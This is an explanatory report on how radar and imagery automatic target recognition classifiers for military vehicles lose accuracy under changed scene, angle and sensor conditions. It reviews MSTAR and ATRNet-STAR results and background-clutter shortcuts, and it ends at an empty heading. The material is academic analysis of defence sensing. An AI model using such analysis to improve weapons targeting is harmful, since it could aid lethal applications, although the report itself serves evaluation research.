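# How much accuracy radar and imagery target classifiers lose when operating conditions change

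## What does a target classifier do, and what counts as a change of operating conditions?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns an object detected in sensor data to a class or type, such as "T-72 tank". *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists better intelligence, fewer deaths from friendly fire and support for autonomous platforms among the military uses of ATR. The data usually come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image of the ground from many pulses sent as the radar moves along its flight path, or from electro-optical (EO) cameras, which record visible light or infrared.

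Engineers have worked on radar target classification for about five decades. On the most widely used public test, the best classifiers now identify about 99% of vehicles correctly. That figure is for images recorded under nearly the same conditions as the training images. In the field, a vehicle may carry different equipment, stand under trees or face the sensor at an angle missing from the training images. Accuracy then falls, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes most of the way to the level of random guessing.

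### From scene to label

A full radar scene can cover a square kilometre or more, far too much to classify at once. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, describe the usual solution, in which a fast pre-screener searches the scene and cuts out chips, small images of perhaps a few hundred square metres around anything that might be a vehicle. A discrimination step then removes false alarms, and a classifier labels the remaining chips. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace this chain to a system that Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. Some designs add a step before classification. For example, the classifier of Masarik et al. (2022) uses an estimate of the vehicle's orientation.

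Nearly all published accuracy figures measure only the naming step. The classifier receives chips that each contain a vehicle from one of the known classes, and it has to pick the class. A real pre-screener also passes many chips that contain no such vehicle. Wise and colleagues describe a run over 100 scenes without target vehicles that produced 1,160 "target-like" chips, including 345 isolated man-made objects such as small buildings and 310 natural ones such as trees and rocks. A classifier with ten vehicle labels has no correct label for any of these. Its accuracy score excludes them, as well as every vehicle the pre-screener missed.

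Classifiers name a target in two main ways. In template matching, engineers store reference chips of each type at closely spaced azimuths (the azimuth is the horizontal angle from which the sensor sees the target, measured from the target's front). The software compares a new chip with all of them and returns the type of the closest match. The other way is to use a trained classifier, today usually a deep neural network, which needs no stored chips to compare against. A training algorithm runs thousands of labelled chips through the network and adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs agree with the labels. The trained network then computes a score for each class from the pixels of a new chip and returns the class with the highest score. Engineers don't have to choose in advance which image features matter, but they also don't know which features the network learned to use, and some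 of these may lie in the ground around the vehicle.

Both approaches depend on the conditions in their reference data. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that matching against stored measurements works only for situations in the database. They favoured a third approach, in which a model predicts what the radar should record from a given vehicle in a supposed situation, such as with its turret turned, and the software compares that prediction with the measurement. Networks have since replaced most such systems in research. They generalize between training examples better than a gallery does, but training does not guarantee their behaviour outside the conditions it covered.

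### What a radar image of a vehicle contains

A radar measures distance by timing echoes. It can separate two objects if their distances from it differ by at least c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse. Masarik et al. give a bandwidth of roughly 600 MHz for the best-known vehicle images, which makes this limit about 0.25 m, close to the quoted resolution of 0.3 m.

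The radar achieves resolution along the flight path by viewing the same spot from changing directions. This resolution equals λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the arc, in radians, over which the radar collects echoes. In the X-band (wavelengths of about 3 cm), a resolution of 0.3 m requires an arc of about 3°, or about 500 m of flight path at a distance of 10 km. No aircraft could carry an antenna that long, so the processor combines the echoes as if a single antenna of that length had recorded them, hence the name "synthetic aperture".

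Most of a vehicle's metal skin is smooth at a wavelength of 3 cm and reflects the pulse away like a mirror. What shows up are the few places that return energy straight to the radar, such as corners where plates meet, or a flat side seen square on. Radar engineers call these scattering centres. In the standard model, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf set out, the echo at frequency f from direction φ is a plain sum,

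E(f, φ) = E₁(f, φ) + E₂(f, φ) + … + Eₙ(f, φ),

with one term per scattering centre, each with its own position, strength and shape. For a straight edge of length L the term contains the factor sinc((2πf/c) · L · sin(φ − φ₀)), where φ₀ is the direction at right angles to the edge. The factor reaches zero at an offset of about λ/2L. For a 3 m edge in the X-band that is 0.3°. An image gathers echoes over some 3°, so the edge stays bright as long as its broadside direction lies inside that arc, and largely vanishes once the vehicle has turned a few degrees further. Other edges light up instead. This is the physics behind the warning of Zhou and colleagues that even small changes of angle can replace the dominant scattering centres of a target.

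The chip also contains a shadow, where the vehicle blocks the pulse from reaching the ground behind it. The shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle (the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks at the target). The rest of the chip is clutter, which comes from the ground and surroundings. Clutter looks grainy because the echoes of many small reflectors within each pixel add up or cancel at random. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar because their tops are nearer to it than their bases. A tree's image can therefore overlap a vehicle in front of it, which is called layover.

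A visible-light camera records sunlight reflected from surfaces, and an infrared camera records mostly the heat that surfaces give off. A person can still recognize outlines in these images, and a turn of a few degrees shifts them only slightly. In Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's comparison, radar and infrared work at night while visible images depend on the light, and only radar responds to the underlying structure of the target. Radar is also the only one of the three that reveals its own position, because it transmits. The images from all three sensors change with the target's pose, so the classifier needs examples from many directions.

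### Sorting the conditions

Keydel, Lee and Moore wrote their tutorial for MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US programme of the 1990s. The programme tested its algorithms under "extended operating conditions" meant to reflect real battlefields. These included views from all around the vehicle at a range of depression angles, changes of squint angle (how far ahead or behind the antenna points, rather than directly sideways), moving parts in other positions, different fitted equipment, differences between vehicles of the same class, and concealment by objects in front of the target or laid over it in the image. The tutorial uses computed images to show how each condition can change a target's signature, but gives no measured loss of accuracy.

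Wise and colleagues sort such conditions by target, environment and sensing, and the scheme has held up well.

- Target conditions concern the vehicle. It may be a variant, meaning another vehicle of the same type that differs in version, fitted equipment or the position of moving parts, or it may carry camouflage.
- Environment conditions are the scene, anything that hides part of the vehicle, and the weather.
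- Sensor conditions are the depression angle and azimuth, the frequency band, the resolution and the polarization (the orientation of the radio wave on sending and on receiving; HH means horizontal for both).

The borders between the groups are a little arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues count camouflage as part of the environment, although a net or coating travels with the vehicle. The groups also do not vary independently. A lower depression angle lengthens the shadow and puts more trees and walls between the radar and the target, so a test of angle is partly a test of concealment.

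Researchers call a test a standard operating condition (SOC) test when its images were taken under nearly the same conditions as the training images, and an extended operating condition (EOC) test when one or more conditions differ markedly. They draw the line between the two in different places. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 kinds of SOC test and more than 33 kinds of EOC test on the MSTAR images alone, so many published scores cannot be compared.

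### MSTAR and the two-degree test

The public MSTAR images come from two campaigns, near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. A Sandia National Laboratories airborne radar recorded them in the X-band with HH polarization, at a resolution of about 0.3 m. The ten classes are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips. Other papers give 14,557, which excludes an artificial test object named "slicy".

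In the usual ten-class test, the classifier trains on 3,671 chips at a depression angle of 17° and is tested on 3,203 chips at 15°. The choice of angles largely reflects what the US Air Force released. All ten types are available at 15° and 17°, but Wise and colleagues count only four at 30° and 45°: the 2S1, the BRDM-2, the ZSU-23-4 and one variant of the T-72. This left little alternative for a ten-class test with separate training and test flights. In 1998, Timothy Ross and colleagues proposed standard experiments on the public release, and the 17°/15° split became customary.

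The change in depression angle from 17° to 15° is very small. A vehicle 2.3 m high casts a shadow of 7.5 m at 17° and 8.6 m at 15°, compared with 2.3 m at 45°. The test also reuses the individual vehicles seen in training. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) includes matching serial numbers and configurations between training and test in its definition of standard operating conditions (SOC).

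Tests with larger changes use fewer classes. In the depression-angle test of *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), a classifier trains on three vehicle types at 17° and is tested on them at 15°, 30° and 45°. In other MSTAR tests, researchers alter existing recordings by adding artificial noise, blurring the resolution from 0.3 m to as much as 0.7 m, or hiding 10% to 50% of the target. They usually simulate hiding by setting pixels to zero, which omits the echoes that a real obstruction such as a tree would send back.

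*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep networks reach nearly 99% accuracy on the basic ten-class test. At that level, they misclassify about 32 of the 3,203 chips, and a method that scores 99.5% classifies 16 more chips correctly than one that scores 99.0%. If the chips were independent, the statistical margin would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. But they show only 14 individual vehicles, at azimuths about a degree apart, so the uncertainty about other vehicles of the same types must be much larger. The test can no longer rank good methods, but Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still treats it as a challenging benchmark.

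### ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR as a replacement for MSTAR. A drone-borne radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses, trucks and special-purpose vehicles. It recorded them in five scenes (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil), at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, in two bands (X and the higher-frequency Ku) and in all four combinations of horizontal and vertical polarization. The resolution is 0.12 to 0.15 m. Each vehicle is offset from the centre of its image chip by a random amount, so a classifier cannot rely on the target being centred, as it can with MSTAR.

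The coverage is uneven. Only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and on bare soil, and the city images are X-band only. Azimuths are 5° apart in the city but 30° apart in the other scenes. Most flights were at night, in light wind and without rain, so the collection provides almost no information about the effects of weather.

The collection's published total of 194,324 images includes the same data in two coordinate systems, with 97,375 images using distances projected onto the ground and 96,949 using distances along the radar's line of sight. Each set holds four polarizations of the same looks, so there are about 24,000 separate looks at a vehicle.

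There are seven official tests. SOC-40 splits the whole collection at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. SOC-50 adds the ten MSTAR classes and trains on far fewer images. The five EOC tests each change one condition:

| Test | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| EOC-Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland |
| EOC-Depression | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° |
| EOC-Azimuth | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° |
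| EOC-Band | X-band | Ku-band |
| EOC-Polarization | HH | The other three combinations |

These changes are large: the smallest change of depression angle is 15°, compared with 2° in the MSTAR test. Four of the five changes concern the sensor and one concerns the environment. None alters the vehicle, so the public evidence on variants and moving parts still comes mainly from MSTAR.

The random split makes SOC-40 an easy test in one respect. If Liu and colleagues split the data image by image, about 97% of the test images have at least one counterpart in the training set that shows the same vehicle on the same pass in another polarization. The published counts of ground-projected images are also identical for the depression and polarization tests, at 24,361 for training and 73,014 for testing, although the line-of-sight counts differ. This may be a copying error, and it would not affect the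 accuracy figures.

### Reading an accuracy figure

Accuracy is the share of chips classified correctly. How good a given accuracy is depends first on the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes, 33% in the three-type depression tests on MSTAR, and 2.5% with the 40 types of ATRNet-STAR. A score of 20% is twice chance in the ten-class test and eight times chance with 40 types, but too low to be useful to an operator in either case. Unequal class sizes slightly raise the score a program can get without using the image. The BMP-2 supplies 587 of the 3,203 chips in the usual MSTAR test, so a program that always answered "BMP-2" would score 18%.

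Accuracy losses are clearest in percentage points, the difference between two accuracies. A fall from 99% to 95% is a loss of four points, but it also means five times as many errors, which anyone who has to act on the classifier's labels will notice.

In ATRNet-STAR, the number of training images changes along with the operating conditions, so a drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the conditions alone. SOC-40 trains on 68,091 ground-projected images, EOC-Azimuth on 18,636 and EOC-Scene on 19,584, and Liu and colleagues found that accuracy declines steadily as the number of training images falls. SOC-50 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. SARATR-X, a network that the same laboratory pre-trained on radar images, scored 96.4% on SOC-40 and 85.2% on SOC-50, where it had 18,071 training images and ten more classes to tell apart. It lost eleven points without any deliberate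 change of conditions. A shortage of images can't explain a fall of 50 or 70 points in the scene or azimuth test, but it could explain most of a fall of five or ten points in one of the other tests.

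## How much of a high score comes from the vehicle itself?

An accuracy of 99% on the usual MSTAR test shows that a network can tell the ten classes apart, but not which part of the chip it uses. A vehicle in MSTAR measures roughly 40 × 40 pixels, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, so it fills about a tenth of a 128 × 128 pixel chip. Most of the rest is clutter. A network can learn from anything that separates the classes, including the ground if it differs from class to class.

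In MSTAR, the ground differs from class to class. Each vehicle apparently stood on one spot while the radar flew past at 17° and again at 15°, so the same patch of ground appears in a class's training and test chips. The scenes are all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how the ground scatters the radar pulse. If the grass around the BTR-70 happened to reflect more strongly than the grass elsewhere, a network could identify the BTR-70 from its bright surroundings. Using clutter in place of the vehicle is called a background shortcut. The usual test can't detect this, because the shortcut works as well at 15° as at 17°. Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the collection details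 that might explain the pattern are not public, so this account is partly inferred from the images.

### Evidence from MSTAR

In 2004, well before deep networks became common in the field, Schumacher and Rosenbach compared classification results on MSTAR with results on images from the British company QinetiQ. Liu and colleagues list the QinetiQ set as 4,006 images of nine vehicle types, at the same 0.3 m resolution as MSTAR but with off-centre vehicles and stronger clutter. According to Shaya, the 2004 paper and a 2005 follow-up by Schumacher and Schiller found that several methods owed their high MSTAR scores to clutter that the training and test images shared. Shaya adds that both papers warned against extrapolating those scores to real conditions, but most of the field kept using the same test.

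In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing examined a network that scored 97.6%. They used Grad-CAM, which marks the areas of an image that contribute most to the network's chosen class. For six of the ten classes, the marked areas lay on the clutter. They also cut the chips along the outlines of the vehicle and shadow. By Shaya's account, vehicle pixels alone gave 97.2% and shadow pixels alone 77.0%. The network therefore used the clutter when it was present, even though it was almost unnecessary for a high score.

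In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* (2018), Zhou, Wang and colleagues did the opposite and trained a network on clutter alone. Shaya reports that it reached more than 40% accuracy, or four times the chance level.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole chips and blacked out parts of the test chips only. Accuracy was 98% on whole chips, 27% with the vehicle hidden and 33% with the clutter hidden. The last two scores are weak evidence that the clutter mattered almost as much as the vehicle, because the 27% came mostly from two classes. With the vehicle hidden, the network still labelled 97% of the ZIL-131 trucks and 88% of the BRDM-2s correctly, while the other eight classes averaged about 9%, roughly chance. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may choose "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain,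 in which case the 97% has little to do with the ground around the truck. The BTR-70 is a better example of a shortcut, because the network identified 70% of these vehicles from clutter alone and only 6% from the vehicle alone.

A network trained on whole chips has never seen one with a large black area, so when its accuracy collapses on such chips, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar black pixels. The vehicle-only results show how much this matters. On the same ten classes, Heiligers and Huizing got 97.2% with a network trained on segmented vehicles, while Belloni and colleagues got 34% with one trained on whole chips. Training on masked chips measures how much information a region contains, whereas masking only at test time measures how much an ordinary network depends on that region, combined with the effect of the unfamiliar black pixels.

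The pixels around the vehicle also contain some information about it. Some echoes bounce off both the vehicle and the ground before they return, and the longer path makes them appear beside the vehicle in the image. Belloni and colleagues give this as another possible reason why the network used the "clutter" area.

Li and colleagues tried to put a number on each region's contribution. They borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players according to what each adds. Here the players are the clutter (C), the target (T) and the shadow (S). Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and faint random noise fills the others. The value of the clutter is then

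φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to the regions already visible, and the weights average this gain over all possible orders of revealing the three regions. Li and colleagues computed each region's value for eight networks and divided it by the total. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% and exceeded the target's in four networks. The network with the largest clutter share, a small ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%.

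In the same experiments, one cue the networks used was the signal-to-clutter ratio, the average brightness of the vehicle relative to that of the ground. This ratio differed between classes in nearly the same way in the training and test sets. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that all classes had similar ratios, the clutter's share fell. It stayed substantial in the largest networks, which could still use the ground's texture because rescaling changes the brightness of the grain but not its pattern. In one small network, A-ConvNet, the clutter's share rose early in training, so the network seems to have learned differences in the ground first.

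An accuracy of 98% can't be cleanly split into a part due to the vehicle and a part due to the ground. The shares describe the network's raw scores, not its accuracy, so a clutter share of 36% does not mean that 36% of the correct answers come from the ground. The shares also depend on partly blanked images, which the network never saw in training. In seven of the eight networks, target and clutter together had the largest extra effect of any pair, beyond the sum of their separate contributions.

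### Removing the vehicle before training

All of these studies used MSTAR. Shaya repeated the test with a modern network and then extended it to ATRNet-STAR, which has five scenes and so might have a weaker link between vehicle and ground. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, an image classifier pretrained on photographs. Shaya trained it three times for each condition, with different random starting values, and reported the average.

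For each chip, Shaya placed a square over the vehicle and trained separate networks on four kinds of input: the whole chip, the chip with the square set to zero, the square alone with everything outside it set to zero, and a map showing only which pixels were masked. Shaya masked the training and test chips the same way, so the test did not introduce black areas that were absent from training. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a data set, so its size could not reveal the class. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, because a bright vehicle could otherwise have affected the brightness of the remaining ground even after it was removed.

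| Test | Whole chip | Background only | Vehicle square only | Mask map only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, SOC-40 | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only figure of 73.3% comes from masking the central 96 × 96 pixels, which leaves a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide. Masking a smaller square of 64 × 64 pixels gave almost the same result, 74.9%. The class information therefore extends well beyond the ground next to the vehicle, and multiple bounces near the hull can't be its main source. The effect doesn't depend on a large network. A small one that Shaya trained from scratch scored 80.6% on whole chips, 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame and 39.9% on an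 eight-pixel frame.

The square does not cover the whole shadow. MSTAR's pixels are about 0.2 m apart, so the edge of the larger square is just under 10 m from the vehicle's centre, and the tip of the 8.6 m shadow of a vehicle 2.3 m high can reach into the frame. The smaller square leaves much more of the shadow visible. Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% with shadows alone, so part of the 74.9% reached with the smaller square may come from the vehicle's outline in the shadow. This matters less for the narrow frames, which contain little or no shadow.

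The mask map is a check on whether the background-only score is an artefact of the masking. ATRNet-STAR vehicles sit off-centre and the black square follows the vehicle, so a network could learn the type from the square's location if chips of one type tended to have similar offsets. The network that received only the map scored 5.2%, twice the chance level, so the square's location reveals a little about the type but accounts for very little of the 63.3%. MSTAR needs no such check because its vehicles are all centred and the square never moves.

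The 63.3% is partly due to the random split in SOC-40, which leaves most test chips with a counterpart from the same pass in the training data. Shaya limited the training data to 800 chips per type, including validation chips, which also explains why the whole-chip score is 90.8% rather than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for ConvNeXt. Even so, if both selections were random, about two-thirds of the test chips still have such a counterpart. A network can match the ground in these pairs even if vehicle type and terrain have no general link. Including several scenes in a data set does not prevent a background shortcut if every scene appears in both training and test.

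### When the scene changes

The official scene test of ATRNet-STAR uses two open scenes for training and city, factory and woodland scenes for testing. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on chips held back from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% of the mask map, so what it had learned about the ground was of little use in the new scenes.

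Long vehicles and shadows can extend beyond ATRNet-STAR's 80-pixel square. The low score on new scenes suggests that these remnants did not supply much of the 63.3% in the SOC-40 test, since some of that advantage should otherwise have survived the change of scene. This may not fully settle the question, because shadows are harder to see among trees and buildings.

With only the vehicle square visible, accuracy on new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. It rose in all three scenes, by 8.6 points in the factory, 8.0 in the city and 3.9 in the woodland. The surroundings had raised accuracy by about two points on familiar scenes but lowered it by eight on new ones, which is direct evidence for the background interference that Liu and colleagues had suspected.

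But eight points is a small part of a 74-point fall. Even the network that saw only the vehicle square dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%, so most of the loss must have other causes. One is that the square still contains a lot of ground, since the median vehicle box is 45 × 45 pixels, about a third of the area of the 80 × 80 square. Another is that the new scenes change the image of the vehicle itself. Buildings and roadside trees block part of the radar pulse, and the images of tall objects overlap the vehicle's, which a mask around the vehicle can't undo.

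The training set is also uneven, and only a quarter the size of the test set. It has 15,360 chips of all 40 types on sandstone, but only 4,224 chips of 11 types on bare soil. The other 29 types appear only on sandstone, so a network has no examples showing that the ground can change while those vehicles stay the same.

The training azimuths are 30° apart and the city images include many directions in between, so the change of scene is partly a change of angle. The change of angle is probably not the main cause of the drop, because the factory images are also 30° apart and Shaya's network did only slightly better on them (23.9%) than on the city images (22.2%). A shortage of chips doesn't explain much on its own either, because the same network reached 83% to 89% at a single familiar angle with about 207 training chips per type in Shaya's separate experiments on viewing angle.

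The 96.8% score on the training scenes is probably too high. If Shaya drew the held-out tenth of the chips at random, nearly every chip in it has a counterpart from the same pass among the training chips. A fairer comparison would start from the score on new passes over the same sandstone, which would be lower. The score on new scenes would still be far too low for use.

The official results from Liu and colleagues are in the same range. Their eight networks for ordinary magnitude images, which record only the strength of the echo in each pixel, scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the new scenes. The table shows some of these networks and two that use complex-valued data, which also record the phase of the echo (its position within the wave cycle).

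| Network | SOC-40 | New scenes, all | Woodland only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDANet (also trained to outline the vehicle) | 89.1% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
| LDSF (complex-valued) | 88.2% | 29.7% | 26.3% |
| MS-CVNet (complex-valued) | 80.9% | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| VGG16 | 88.8% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| ViT | 76.4% | 12.9% | 2.0% |

The two best networks on familiar scenes, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt, were among the weaker ones on new scenes. HDANet did best on new scenes, but anyone who chose a classifier by its SOC-40 score would have passed over it. In the woodland, SARATR-X did no better than random guessing among the 40 types.

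Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 20.0% in the woodland, nearly five times the official ConvNeXt figure. Both are versions of the same design and use the same official split into training and test scenes, so how the images are prepared and the network is trained can matter as much as the choice of network. Differences of a few points in this test therefore don't mean much.

Shaya's study is a single-author preprint that tests two networks, each with one training recipe and no search for better settings. Three runs per condition show that the results don't depend on the random starting values, but they don't show how the results would vary with other vehicles or places. Setting pixels to zero also adds a sharp artificial edge around the square, and using the same masks in training and test limits this effect without removing it. The code is public, and the MSTAR part agrees with two decades of earlier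 work. The scene result of 22.8% lies within the official range. The eight-point gain from masking the surroundings still needs to be replicated by someone else.

### Can a classifier learn to ignore the ground?

The most direct remedy is to cut the vehicle out of its background, by segmentation or with a box. On familiar scenes this lowers accuracy only a little. The drop was 0.4 percentage points on MSTAR in Heiligers and Huizing's tests, and 0.6 on MSTAR and 3.5 on SOC-40 in Shaya's. On new scenes, accuracy rose by eight points in Shaya's tests, and HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as name it, had the best official score. HDANet also differs from the other networks in its attention mechanism (the part that weights some areas of the image more than others), so the outlining task may explain only part of its advantage.

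Shaya used boxes that human labellers drew with the help of optical reference images and records of each vehicle's position. In the field, the software would have to find the vehicle's outline itself, and it would place some boxes badly among trees and walls. A tight outline can also cut off faint parts of the vehicle, and removing the shadow along with the clutter discards information about the vehicle's height.

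A second remedy keeps the ground in the image but breaks its link with the vehicle's class. Geng and colleagues (2023) replaced the clutter in MSTAR chips with other clutter. According to Shaya, they reported that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when the test chips were swapped this way, and they proposed the same kind of swap to produce more varied training chips. A network trained on images of a BTR-70 on many kinds of ground is less likely to associate it with one of them. However, a vehicle pasted into another clearing keeps the reflections and shadow it had in the old one, and no tree hides it or leans over it. Success on swapped chips would therefore show that a network can handle different open ground, but not that it can recognize vehicles in a wood.

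*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* tries to solve the problem inside the network. A second network takes the same chip as input and produces weights that multiply the features extracted by the first. Training rewards correct classification from both the original and the reweighted features, and aims to give vehicle features large weights and ground features small ones. On the standard MSTAR test, this raised accuracy from 92.8% to 98.6% for VGG16, from 95.7% to 98.2% for ResNet18 and from 98.4% to 99.2% for A-ConvNet.

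These gains are poor evidence that the networks stopped using the ground. The ground helps identify the class in the standard test, so suppressing it should leave the score unchanged or lower it slightly. The method also adds a complete second network, and the extra capacity could account for some of the improvement. Smaller gains at a 30° depression angle and on other versions of the T-72 suggest that the features are better in general. Tests on chips with new or swapped clutter would be needed to show that the ground matters less, but the paper includes none.

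Complex-valued data look more promising in the scene test. LDSF and MS-CVNet scored 29.7% and 26.1%, ahead of every magnitude network except HDANet. They kept most of that accuracy in the woodland, where the magnitude networks other than HDANet dropped below 7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that complex-valued methods better distinguish targets from clutter. However, LDSF also represents the vehicle as a graph of its scattering centres, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of phase. Both networks do worse than the best magnitude networks on familiar scenes, and phase is more sensitive than magnitude to changes in angle and radar settings.

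The last candidate is pre-training on radar images. Before training on any labels, SARATR-X learned to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Shaya ran the same masking experiments on it and found that it attended to vehicles less well than ConvNeXt, which starts from ordinary photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on SOC-40, which is 5.9 and 4.2 points more than ConvNeXt. SARATR-X scored higher on background alone in every run, although the two networks were practically equal on whole chips.

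Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The experiment shows that SARATR-X can extract more class information from the background when it has nothing else, but not how much it uses the background when the vehicle is also visible. The scene test offers some support for Shaya's reading, since masking the surroundings raised SARATR-X from 16.8% to 26.1%, a slightly larger gain than ConvNeXt's. One possible explanation is that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images trains the model to represent terrain, which covers most of each image, but Shaya did not test this.

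The comparison also has a technical limitation, because SARATR-X requires images of 224 × 224 pixels and Shaya had to enlarge the chips from 128 × 128. The ranking of the two networks also differs between studies. On new scenes, Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X three points ahead of ConvNeXt, whereas Shaya found it six points behind. SARATR-X scored below 20% on new scenes in both studies.

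## How much accuracy is lost when the viewing angle changes?

Changing the depression angle changes the whole image chip. The shadow gets longer or shorter, the upper parts of the vehicle shift, different points appear bright, and the ground looks different. Much of this can be calculated, which helps in judging the test results.

### How the image changes with depression angle

For a vehicle of height h on flat ground and a depression angle δ, the shadow is h / tan(δ) long. Layover follows a similar formula. The roof is nearer to the radar than the base by h · sin(δ), which the processor turns into a shift of h · tan(δ) because it assumes that every echo comes from flat ground. (In a satellite photograph taken off the vertical, tall objects lean the other way.) For a vehicle 2.5 m high, the formulas give:

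| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Shift of the roof towards the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 17° | 8.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

Between 15° and 30°, the shadow loses more than half its length, while the roof moves by less than a metre. Between 45° and 60°, the shadow shrinks by only 1.1 m, but the roof moves by 1.8 m. Ground detail also gets coarser at steep angles. With ATRNet-STAR's bandwidth of 1,200 MHz, the radar can separate points 0.125 m apart along the line of sight, or 0.13 m apart on the ground at 15° and 0.25 m at 60°.

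The bright points also change. A flat plate that leans back 30° from the vertical faces the radar squarely at a depression angle of 30°. In the X-band, a plate 1 m high stays bright for only about a degree on either side of that angle. Corners where three plates meet reflect energy back over tens of degrees, which is probably part of why a classifier can recognize a vehicle from a moderately different angle. Zhou and colleagues say that these changes make images of the same type vary more and different types harder to separate.

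Nearby objects obscure vehicles differently at different viewing angles. At 15°, a tree 5 m high casts a 19 m shadow, which can darken a vehicle well behind it. At 60°, its shadow is only 3 m long, but its crown shifts almost 9 m towards the radar in the image and can cover a vehicle in front of it. A network trained at 15° among trees and buildings has therefore learned mostly from vehicles in shadow, but at 60° it has to classify vehicles overlaid with bright echoes from other objects.

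### Early results on MSTAR

Most of the older evidence comes from three MSTAR vehicle types: the 2S1 howitzer, the BRDM-2 scout car and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared 18 methods trained on 896 chips at 17° and tested on 863 chips at 30° and 878 at 45°. Their survey reports average accuracies of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°, but these figures match only the first 14 methods in its list of results. The averages for all 18 are 96.4% and 73.2%.

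At 45°, accuracy ranges from 36.32%, barely above the chance level of 33%, to 91.72%, but 15 of the 18 methods score between 69% and 78%. Accuracy at 30° is a poor predictor of accuracy at 45°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's own method was the best at 30° but fell from 99.61% to 70.87%, while the best method at 45° had scored a fairly ordinary 98.71% at 30°.

Most of these methods use sparse representation, which rebuilds a test chip as a weighted sum of a few training chips and assigns it to the class whose chips rebuild it best. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf think this smooths out small changes in reflection, which makes the methods more robust. Their comparison has only one entry for convolutional networks, so it gives little evidence of how well deep networks work at a new angle.

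Wang, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR*, tested a deep network on these three types and the T-72. Trained at 17° and tested at 30°, it scored 94.01%, compared with 99.13% on the usual ten-class test. Its error rate rose from about 0.9% to 6%, even though it had only four classes to tell apart. Accuracy was lowest for the T-72, at 88.19%, but the test images showed a different T-72 from the one in the training images, so the angle was not the only change. The other three types averaged 95.8%. Older methods scored 75% to 80% on the same test.

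Background cues may have raised all these scores. Liu and colleagues note that most public MSTAR images come from one of its three grassland sites. If each vehicle stayed on the same spot for the steeper passes, a classifier could still identify it partly from the ground around it at 30°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that methods using small and large image chips did about equally well in the depression test, which suggests that the ground mattered less in that test. But even their smallest chips, at 64 × 64 pixels, contain more ground than vehicle.

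### Depression angle on ATRNet-STAR

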